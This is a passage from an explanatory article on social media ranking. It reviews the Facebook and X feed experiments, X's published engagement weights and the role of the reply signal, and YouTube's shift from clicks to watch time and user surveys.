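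This distinction helps to describe what Facebook did, but it doesn't remove the problem for the trial, because a demotion changes what a user in the control group sees whether the company calls it ranking or moderation. Later in the dispute, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* repeated the critics' complaint that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the measures.

Even without an emergency, Facebook's penalties for false content would also make the result hard to interpret. According to Bagchi and colleagues, the trial classed sources as untrustworthy once they had two or more reports against them. Facebook similarly reduced the reach of Pages with two false posts in 90 days. Such demotions have no effect in a chronological feed, which has no ranking scores. The increase in untrustworthy content may therefore reflect the loss of Facebook's penalties, and it is weak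 evidence about whether predicted comments and shares favour or disfavour unreliable sources.

### How false posts spread in the same months

González-Bailón and colleagues also reconstructed how posts spread through Facebook during the election. They covered about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. For each post with at least 100 reshares, they had data on its diffusion tree, which starts with the original post and gains a branch with each reshare. The tree's depth is the number of steps in its longest chain, and its breadth is the largest number of reshares at any one step. For example, a celebrity's post that fans share directly produces a broad, shallow tree, while a rumour that passes from friend to friend produces a deep, narrow one.

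Most posts that were widely shared spread from Pages to large audiences. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false spread more slowly and relied much more on long chains between individual users. Even among posts with the same number of reshares, the false ones had deeper trees, meaning that they passed through more successive reshares. Individual users started 89 per cent of the roughly 114,000 large trees of misinformation. The researchers estimate that about 1 per cent of users accounted for most reshares of misinformation.

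This agrees with Facebook's 2019 finding that shares of shares were more likely to be false, but it suggests a different reason. Facebook penalised Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted misinformation, but didn't apply the same penalties to ordinary users until 2021. González-Bailón and colleagues think this gap is the simplest explanation for the long chains. Pages still spread false posts more effectively when the posts got through. Of the large misinformation trees, 10.6 per cent of those started by Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7 per cent of those started by users. If the researchers are right, deep reshares were a good sign of misinformation partly because Facebook had made it harder to spread misinformation more directly through Pages and Groups.

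Between 1 July and 1 December, the number of large misinformation trees fell by about 90 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for large trees of all kinds. Daily views of these false posts fell from about 50 million at the start to near zero just before the election. They jumped the day after it, declined again, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew the emergency measures.

The researchers attribute most of the decline to moderation, because they would have expected misinformation to increase as the election approached. They can't prove this, because they don't know how much misinformation people were trying to post and don't have a full record of what Facebook did. Their count also relies on fact-checkers' ratings, so it omits posts that nobody checked. Still, because the decline began in July, the control group's feed was probably unusual from the first day of the trial, not only after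 3 November. The chronological group would have benefited too, since a false post that stops spreading reaches fewer people in any kind of feed.

### Which internal claims the trials test

The chronological trial supports one claim from the Facebook employee's 2018 presentation "Is Ranking Good?", that people use Facebook less when ranking is off. It is weaker evidence about the reforms that employees had proposed. Iyer and Schroeder point out that the internal documents never recommended a chronological feed as a reasonable alternative, although Haugen has suggested one. Facebook had built up its pool of candidate posts on the assumption that software would sort them. A feed in date order cannot hold back accounts that post constantly. A chronological feed of only friends' original posts might work very differently.

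The reshare trial comes closer to the internal proposals. It supports the claim that untrustworthy content is concentrated among reshares, and it shows how much removing them reduces use. But employees had mostly wanted to slow down deep reshares or remove downstream MSI from the ranking score, which would have left reshares in the feed. Those changes would probably have reduced time spent, news knowledge and untrustworthy content by less than removing reshares did, though no trial in the project measured this.

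Neither trial tested the 2018 weights. By the time they began, Facebook had reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts, and it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero about a week later. The control group therefore had a milder version of the feed that employees had complained about.

The trials also did not test the claims by BuzzFeed's chief executive and the European parties that Facebook's ranking changed what they posted. Publishers had little reason to adapt to a trial with 23,000 participants, about one in 9,000 of the 208 million active adult users in the United States whose politics the project's researchers could estimate. The same was true of Facebook's own small tests of MSI. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes this limitation in the chronological trial. Iyer and Schroeder consider the incentive to produce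 divisive posts the most robust criticism of social media, and only an experiment on whole communities could test it properly.

Timing also limits the conclusions. Tucker told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that the answer might have been different if the trial had lasted two years instead of three months, or had not taken place during an election, when people were also getting political news from television and radio. Participants had also used ranked feeds for years before the trial, so the researchers could test only the effect of stopping ranking, which may differ from the effect of starting it. In a later seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, summarised in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), switching the ranked feed on moved users' political opinions to the right, but switching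 it off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

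## Twitter's feed against what its users say they want

The Meta trials measured people's general attitudes weeks after their feeds had changed. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual tweets, the kind of question Facebook's own researchers had recommended. Their audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), compares Twitter's ranked feed, a chronological feed and a feed built from the users' answers about what they wanted to see. In the summer of 2023, a second team paid users to switch feeds for seven weeks.

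### Asking about each tweet

The audit had 806 participants, all American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in each person's chronological feed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both feeds, so each person rated about 18 different ones.

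For each tweet, participants said how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right, and said whether it changed their view of people on each side and whether it expressed hostility towards the opposing side. The researchers call this hostility out-group animosity. Finally, participants answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" to whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

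More than half of the participants took part more than once, which gave the researchers 1,730 pairs of feeds. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which matters in a study with 26 outcomes because people who choose their outcomes after seeing the results can nearly always find an apparent effect.

### How much angrier the ranked feed was

| Outcome | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference in standard deviations |
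|---|---|---|---|
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Tweets with out-group animosity | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Feeling towards the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Feeling towards one's own side (−2 to 2) | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.08 |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |

The averages for the first four outcomes are low because Milli and colleagues counted every non-political tweet as zero.

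The standard deviation here measures how much participants' chronological feeds differ from one another. For hostile tweets it is about 13 percentage points, so an increase of 0.24 standard deviations is about 3 points, which takes the average to 11.6 per cent. The share of hostile tweets therefore rose by more than a third. The ranked feed added about one hostile tweet for every 32 shown, and another study cited in the audit found that people view about 30 tweets in a session.

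These figures can't be compared with the limits on polarisation from the Meta trials, although both are in standard deviations. The audit measured the effects people reported just after reading a tweet, and those effects could be gone by the next day.

The two feeds had almost the same number of political tweets, but those in the ranked feed were angrier. Readers detected anger in 62 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Measured as in the table, authors' anger in political tweets was 0.75 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed, and readers' own anger was 0.37 higher. Readers thought worse of the other side after reading 38 per cent of the ranked feed's political tweets, compared with 34 per cent of the chronological feed's.

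The ranked feed left readers slightly happier (0.12 standard deviations), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, because they assumed that a platform wants its users to come back in a good mood.

Because readers might misjudge an author's mood or politics, the researchers also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the tweets. Its labels showed a similar increase in hostility and an even larger increase in the anger of political tweets.

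The study's timing is a more serious problem, because Platformer had reported that month that Twitter was artificially boosting the tweets of its new owner, Elon Musk, which he denied. Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times among the top ten tweets of the ranked feeds, or about once in every 12 places, compared with 151 times in the chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues found that he received far more amplification than any other account. If Platformer was right, they were partly measuring a special rule for Musk, and his tweets may account for some of the partisanship they found.

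### Which tweets people wanted

Across all tweets, the ranked feed was only slightly better at showing people what they wanted. Participants said they wanted to see 65 per cent of its tweets, compared with 63 per cent of the chronological feed's, and said they did not want to see 13 per cent of each. People spend more time on Twitter with the ranked feed, but by this measure they are only slightly more satisfied.

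The ranked feed did worse than the chronological feed on political tweets. Participants said they did not want 22 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16 per cent in the chronological feed. The standardised difference in preference was −0.18. This is evidence against the idea that Twitter's ranking simply gives people the politics they want, though participants still said they wanted 56 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked feed.

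Besides hostility, political disagreement may explain why participants didn't want some of the tweets. About 77 per cent of participants leaned left, and for these participants the ranked feed raised the share of political tweets that came from the right from 8 to 16 per cent. Right-leaning participants saw 21 per cent from the left in both feeds. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) suggests that Democrats reply to posts that conflict with their values and the algorithm then shows them more such posts.

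### A feed ranked by users' answers

Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to build a third feed for each participant. They gave a tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then took the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. They also tried a version that subtracted half a point from any tweet with out-group animosity. Because the answers were a full point apart, the penalty only affected the order of tweets that had received the same answer. A hostile tweet that the user wanted still ranked above a polite one to which they were indifferent.

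| Feed | Tweets with out-group animosity | Author's anger (0 to 4) | Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | Feeling towards the other side (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 8.5% | 0.35 | 0.94 | −0.11 |
| Twitter's ranking | 11.6% | 0.55 | 1.03 | −0.15 |
| Stated preference | 9.3% | 0.40 | 1.25 | −0.13 |
| Stated preference with penalty | 5.4% | 0.34 | 1.28 | −0.10 |

Ranking posts by what users said they wanted removed about three-quarters of the hostility that Twitter's engagement ranking had added, and it made readers happier than either the engagement-ranked feed or the chronological feed did. But the resulting feed was still slightly angrier and more hostile than the chronological one.

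This feed also scored far higher on whether people wanted its tweets, but that result is circular because the researchers used the same participants' answers to choose the tweets and to measure the feed.

The improvement came with a bias towards the user's own side. The feed based on stated preferences showed fewer tweets from the other side than Twitter's ranking did, and less hostility towards the user's own side. The share of political tweets hostile to the other side hardly changed, at 33 per cent compared with 34 per cent under Twitter's ranking. Participants mostly wanted to stop seeing insults aimed at people like themselves. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how their tweets affected users' feelings about either side.

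By contrast, an earlier study by Agan and colleagues, which the audit discusses, found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be more deliberate, so time to reflect doesn't remove it.

The half-point penalty corrected much of the tilt, cutting the share of political tweets hostile to the other side to 17 per cent without showing people more from their own side. The feed satisfied their stated preferences just as well. This was possible because the average participant wanted about 11 of their 18 or so tweets and only ten could appear, so there was often a choice between tweets they liked equally.

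Both feeds drew on a very small pool of tweets, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them. A real platform could search hundreds of tweets and might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to read. But it would also have to predict which tweets people would say they want.

### Whether to trust the answers

Stated preferences can be aspirational. People may tell a researcher that they want thoughtful tweets but then spend their time reading arguments. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than survey answers, partly because the answers may not predict what people do and partly because participants may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

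The audit gives some reason to think that participants were candid. They kept nearly all the hostility towards their opponents and objected to the hostility towards themselves, whereas people trying to look respectable would presumably have rejected both. They were also judging tweets they had just read, while someone who ticks "less politics" in a settings menu has to imagine an example.

Behaviour is also an ambiguous guide to what users want, as with Facebook's angry and "haha" reactions. An aspiration can be a real preference, since someone can sincerely want to spend less time on quarrels and still sometimes fail.

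Nobody used the third feed, so the audit can't show whether people would have found it pleasant and stayed or found it dull and left. Milli and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stated preferences while still using engagement signals.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

The audit took snapshots of feeds, so it couldn't measure how reading one for weeks affects people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this. Twitter became X in July 2023, as the trial began. Users could choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers could run the trial without the company's help.

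The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and completing a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 85 per cent said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. Data from a browser extension that some of them ran showed 89 per cent compliance.

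Before the trial, 76 per cent of participants had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological feed. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The Meta trial had tested only the effect of switching the ranked feed off.

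| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

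All the effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Switching it on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties, which agrees with the Meta trial.

The researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index, so the finding doesn't rest only on four significant results that could have been picked from a long list. Switching the algorithmic feed on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index by only 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 on either side, so a reversal as large as the original shift is very unlikely. A small sample can't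 explain the difference, since three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison.

The researchers attribute this to people following new accounts. Using data from the browser extension, they found that posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts by news organisations were 58 per cent less common. Conservative posts were 20 per cent more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3 per cent more common. People who switched ranking on then followed more conservative activists. By the end of the trial, conservative accounts supplied 60 per cent more of the posts in these people's chronological feeds than in the feeds of those who had never switched. People who turn ranking off still follow the accounts they found through it.

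This explanation fits the data, but the two groups also differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that they can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger wish for control. They also describe their finding as the effect of "initial exposure" to the algorithm, which slightly overstates it, since many of these users had probably seen the ranked feed before they opted out of it.

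The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. However, the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The trial can't separate the effect of ranking by engagement from any political choices that X's management may have made. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts well before Musk bought the company, so he is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

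### The chronological feed as a baseline

Both studies compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which favours whoever posts most often and so is not a neutral baseline. In the audit's chronological feeds, the three accounts with the most places were Reuters with 532, the *New York Times* with 529 and FatKidDeals with 407. Reuters had only 14 places in the ranked feeds.

Reuters headlines are rarely angry, so a feed with many of them will seem calm. Some of the audit's gap of 0.24 standard deviations may therefore arise more because the ranked feed shows fewer tweets from news agencies than because it promotes hostile ones. A different baseline, such as one recent tweet from each account a person follows, might have produced a smaller or larger gap.

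Frequent posters aren't always news agencies, though, and they can also gain from engagement ranking. In a study described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological feed with one that ranked "super-posters" lower to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. But the researchers had also designed it to make toxic posts less likely and constructive ones more likely, so ranking super-posters lower may not explain all of the improvement.

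The audit may also have understated the effect of ranking, because the ranked feed influences which accounts people follow. If ranking had already led participants to follow angrier accounts, their chronological feeds would also have been angrier, and comparing the two feeds would have missed that part of the effect.

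## X's published weights and its reply signal

On 31 March 2023, a month after the audit by Milli and colleagues, Twitter released much of its recommendation code and, separately, the weights in its ranking formula. X published new weights in August 2026. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like in the 2023 weights and 10 times as much in the 2026 weights. Giving replies so much weight is risky because people often reply to posts they object to. A study published on 17 August 2026 suggested that replies were steering X's feed away from its users' own values. The next day, X's former head of product said that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get attention, and that the company had already made a correction.

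### The weights of 2023 and 2026

Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before Twitter did. Twitter kept the weights outside the main code because it changed them often. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an independent guide to the release, the main repository has zeros as placeholders for the weights, and the real numbers come from a readme file in a second repository.

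Early accounts of the weights conflicted. One reading, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, gave a like 30 points, a retweet 20 and a reply only 1. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, Twitter's engineers then said that the weights people had found in the code dated from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive, and replaced them. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, put a reply at 27 retweets, twice the figure in the later lists. Its other figures match those lists, so it may be based on the readme from before Twitter updated it.

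PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to publish the code for X's new algorithm and to repeat the release every four weeks. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* found that an earlier release that year had left out the weights. X published the weights in August.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
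| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 (20 for some posts by friends) |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Quote, or share by direct message | not listed | 5 each |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Copy the link to share it | not listed | 20 |
| Visit the author's profile | 12 | 0 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −74 (same signal) | −58.8 |
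| Block the author | not listed | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 column follows Landian News and *Engagement Weight Calculator*, which agree. The August 2026 study by Epstein and colleagues also cites Twitter's own readme for a reply counting 27 times as much as a like. The 2026 column follows Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) give the same values for likes, replies and copied links. All three are outsiders' readings of X's code, and their agreement makes a copying error unlikely.

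### What a weight multiplies

Like Facebook and others, X uses a weighted sum, in which each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take a certain action. Suppose X's model makes the following predictions about two posts and gives every other action a probability of zero.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score in 2023 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
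| A | 10% | 1% | 0.185 | 0.10 |
| B | 2% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Under the 2023 weights, post A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185, and post B scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.55. The viewer is five times as likely to like A, but B ranks first because the viewer is four times as likely to reply to it. Cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 keeps B first but reduces its score from about three times A's to about twice A's. X would have to cut the reply weight below 1.33 to put A first.

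X's formula multiplies each of the 2026 weights by the estimated chance that a viewer will take that action. If a viewer has a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting a post, the report weight of 234 lowers the post's score in that viewer's feed by 0.0234, which is as much as a 4.7 per cent chance of a like would add. Many users who saw the weights read them as points for actions that had already happened, so they divided 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The formula doesn't subtract 234 points when someone reports a post, as JOPR explains, and X's programmers have added a long comment to the code to correct the mistake.

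The weights partly reflect how rare each action is, so they are not a reliable guide to what X values. According to Twitter's readme, quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, engineers first set the weights so that each kind of action would contribute "a near-equal amount to the score" on average, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Under the initial rule, an action 27 times rarer than a like gets 27 times the weight, even if the company considers the two equally important. X's 2026 code contains a similar explanation, so the weight of 20 for copying a link partly reflects how seldom people do it. *X published the real rules of reach* goes further than the weights justify when it advises that making posts people forward is "the whole game."

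A small weight can also understate a signal's effect. In 2026, X gives each second it expects a viewer to spend on a post a weight of only 0.004, but the number of seconds can be much larger than a probability. If the formula uses the seconds directly, a post expected to hold someone for ten seconds gains 0.04, as much as from an 8 per cent chance of a like. JOPR cautions that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of viewing time, an ambiguous signal, from Twitter's formula. However, *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists viewing time among the signals that Twitter's code could already weight but whose weights the company hadn't disclosed.

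The formula does penalise posts that annoy people. Under the 2026 weights, post B loses its lead over post A if the viewer is 0.3 percentage points more likely to click "not interested" on it (0.003 × 43.2 = 0.13, against a lead of 0.11). The Space Lab concludes that ragebait has become a riskier way to get reach. This may be true for posts that people mute or dismiss. But someone who enjoys arguing, or feels they have to answer, may reply angrily every day without touching those buttons, and the formula would count those replies in the posts' favour.

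### Replies and users' own values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* tests whether the feed favours posts that fit what users say they care about. Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism (Stanford University, 2026), and installed a browser extension that recorded their "For You" and "Following" feeds. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

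The researchers examined posts from accounts that participants already followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed. X was more likely to show posts expressing tradition, conformity to rules or the security of society, and less likely to show posts expressing care for others, dependability or concern for all people.

They then used a rank correlation to compare each participant's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking of values in the posts. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings have the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The algorithm's selection from those posts went slightly against people's values, with an average of −0.15. The table gives the correlations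 by party.

| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the algorithm favoured, in a repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it concerns X's choice among posts from followed accounts, not recommended posts from strangers. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well to begin with, so a participant's ranked feed could still have reflected their values overall, though less closely than the accounts they had chosen did. Epstein and colleagues measured values, not "ragebait" as Engadget's headline said, and a post about tradition need not be angry. The evidence that Twitter's ranking favours anger comes from the 2023 audit.

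Replies are the researchers' main explanation. People liked and reposted things that matched their values, but the posts they replied to showed almost no match. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the interactions recorded, but a large weight can make up for that. Of every 1,000 interactions, 68 would be replies, worth 918 points at the 2023 weight, and 932 would be likes and reposts, worth between 466 and 932 points depending on the mix. Replies would therefore supply between half and two-thirds of the points from these three actions. At the 2026 weight of 5, they would supply between about a quarter and two-fifths, still well above their share of interactions. This estimate treats the actions people took as a guide to what X predicted.

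Epstein and colleagues think this could create a loop in which a Democrat replies to a post to object to it, X's model learns that they reply to such posts, and it shows them more. The loop would affect Republicans less because the posts they reply to conflict less with their values. The researchers' other explanation is that the model may learn from what is popular across X. The posts with the most likes, reposts and replies were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats', so the model may favour such posts for all users, including Democrats who never argue in replies.

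The second explanation may be enough by itself. The paper describes a single estimate of how strongly the algorithm favours each value. If that estimate is the same for every user, the gap between the parties only means that Democrats care less about the values X favours, not that X treats a Democrat differently because of how they reply. Evidence for the loop would have to be about individuals, for example that people who reply to posts they dislike later see more of them.

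The data on replies are also limited. The 24 hours of recorded behaviour included 961 likes, reposts and replies with value labels, from 149 people. If the 6.8 per cent refers to these, the table's figures for replies are based on about 65 replies. In the paper, the researchers call for a larger, causal test. They were less cautious in an article in Fast Company Middle East, where they called the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun" and said that what the algorithm amplifies is more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. That ratio means little because one of the two numbers is so close to zero, and in the repeat study the Republicans' figure had the opposite sign.

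Nobody outside X knows what weight a reply had during the study. Epstein and colleagues cite the weight from March 2023, more than a year before they collected their data. It had fallen to 5 by August 2026, and X could have lowered it at any time between those dates.

### The boost for friends' posts

X changed its use of replies a month before the study came out. Nikita Bier, then head of product, announced what Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* describes as a "small tweak" to show people more from their mutuals, the accounts they follow that also follow them. Bier said the algorithm had been missing this, which made the replies under a post feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize".

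He gave a further reason on 18 August, after leaving that job. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces his post, in which he said the study's finding was "no longer true". He wrote that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing ragebait, and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. The company had therefore given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" the previous month, which he claimed had reduced ragebait by roughly 90 per cent.

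The August code contains a change of this kind, but it appears smaller than the one Bier described. JOPR found that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for an original post by a mutual, which raises the weight to 20, four times the usual value. Bier may have confused adding 15 with multiplying by 15, or X may have changed the setting after July. The boost affects only the part of the score that comes from a predicted reply, so a friend's photo that nobody would answer gains almost nothing.

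In the earlier example, if a friend wrote post A and a stranger wrote post B, the change reverses their order. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so B's 0.21 becomes about 0.16. Before the change, A scored 0.10 and ranked below B. With a reply weight of 20, A scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 and ranks above B. X now gives a predicted reply to a stranger a quarter of the weight it gives a predicted reply to a friend, close to the 0.3 multiplier Facebook used for interactions between strangers in 2018.

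The change could therefore push a good deal of ragebait down the feed. But the stranger's post still gains points for the replies it would provoke, and it will rise again whenever a user's friends have posted little. People who mainly follow news organisations and celebrities, few of whom follow them back, would hardly benefit. If the friend had written post B, it would score 0.01 + 0.80 = 0.81, so the change would give the biggest boost to the friends who start the most arguments.

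Bier's account is the best support so far for the idea that replies were a main cause, since he had run the product and was admitting a fault in it. But he published no data, and X hasn't formally responded to the study, according to Engadget. Outsiders can confirm from the code that replies count for more than likes and that friends' posts get extra weight, but not that the reply predictor was the largest source of ragebait or that ragebait fell by 90 per cent. Epstein and colleagues can't settle those questions either, because their data are from 2024. Engadget's writer said that his own feed didn't seem to match Bier's account, but one person's feed is weak evidence.

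A claim like Bier's would normally come from an A/B test. If X ran one, it could publish its definition of ragebait, the number of users in the test, and how much ragebait they saw with and without the boost.

### What the code leaves out

Published weights show how much each predicted action counts in the score that sorts the feed, a detail that Facebook's leaked documents left unclear. Outsiders can also use them to correct mistakes, such as the claim about 468 likes, and researchers can use them to decide which signals to study. Narayanan considers this information essential to transparency and points out that a platform can release it without releasing any code.

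The weights are of limited use without the probabilities they multiply. In 2023, Twitter withheld its trained models and the data behind them because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. Without them, outsiders couldn't work out why a particular person saw a particular tweet, or whether the system favoured one kind of tweet over another. Narayanan argues that data matter far more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. In May 2026, X (2026) added a pipeline that outsiders can run from start to finish. This helps them check how the steps fit together, but they would also need X's current model and its records of real users to find out what users see.

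Twitter also left out most of the code for training the software that detects rule-breaking posts, because it feared people would use the code to avoid detection. Platforms often demote posts that come close to breaking a rule, and they do so without telling the author. A post could therefore score high on predicted replies and still reach few people, for reasons that don't appear in the release.

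Outsiders have to trust that X is running the code it published, with the published settings. Engineers could change Twitter's weights without installing new code, and could give different users different weights. X's 2026 code also contains several optional features that are off by default. One would multiply the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.00001 for new users, which would all but remove those posts from their feeds. X could turn this on without changing the published code.

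Even with accurate settings, nobody could tell how far a post would travel. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, but Narayanan explains that the effect on reach could be smaller or larger than that. A higher score might lift a tweet over several competitors in one feed and over none in another, and the users who then see it affect what the model predicts for others.

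Amnesty International (2025) used X's public code to assess the platform's part in the violence that followed false claims about an attacker in Britain in the summer of 2024. The code can show that X's design rewarded posts for the replies they were likely to get. To measure how much that design added to the spread of the claims, Amnesty would have needed X's settings from that summer and records of who saw which posts.

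## Surveys as a ranking signal at YouTube and Facebook

X's published weights multiply predictions of what a viewer will do. YouTube and Facebook also predict what a viewer would say about a video or post if asked, and use that prediction in ranking. They can survey only a small sample of people, so they use a model to predict everyone else's answers.

### From clicks to watch time

YouTube's first recommendations, in 2008, appeared on a single "Trending" page that ranked videos by popularity and was the same for everyone. Few people used it, according to a 2021 post on YouTube's blog by Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the later system. By 2011, he writes, the company had learned that a click didn't mean someone had watched the video. For example, a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on a title that promises footage, find someone in a bedroom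 talking about the match, then click on another video and find the same.

Goodrow writes that views immediately fell by 20 per cent when YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012. YouTube announced at the time that total watch time rose immediately, but didn't say by how much. If both statements are right, the average view became at least 25 per cent longer (1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25).

Some creators lost much of their income. Goodrow told Business Insider about a man who rang to say that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow described the videos as "misleading", though he admitted the caller hadn't used that word. Other creators tried to adapt by making shorter videos, so that more viewers would reach the end, or longer ones, to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups they were mistaken, because it rewarded videos for lengthening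 the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next.

In its announcement, YouTube treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. For commercial reasons, it also wanted to compete with television for several hours of the average household's day. By 2021, Goodrow was more doubtful about the link with happiness. "Not all watchtime is equal," he wrote, recalling nights when he had stayed up watching random videos instead of learning a language.

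### Time that viewers say they value

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent on the video as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five stars. Arab News reported that an earlier version used a large, continuous survey to promote videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently.

YouTube hasn't published how it combines ratings with watch time. The simplest method would be to multiply the expected minutes watched by the chance of a high rating, as in this invented example.

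| Video | Expected watch time | Chance of four or five stars | Expected valued watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feud | 10 minutes | 30% | 3.0 minutes |
| Language lesson | 6 minutes | 70% | 4.2 minutes |

Watch time alone puts the feud first, and valued watch time puts the lesson first.

It is uncertain how much the surveys count in practice. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, and cites a paper by Google engineers. That paper, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019), describes a ranking system with several competing objectives. A summary titled *Zhao 2019* lists clicks and viewing time as the system's engagement signals, and likes and shares among its satisfaction signals. Cunningham and colleagues note that the satisfaction objectives also included survey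 data. A company that says it optimises for satisfaction in this sense may still be relying heavily on recorded actions such as likes and shares.

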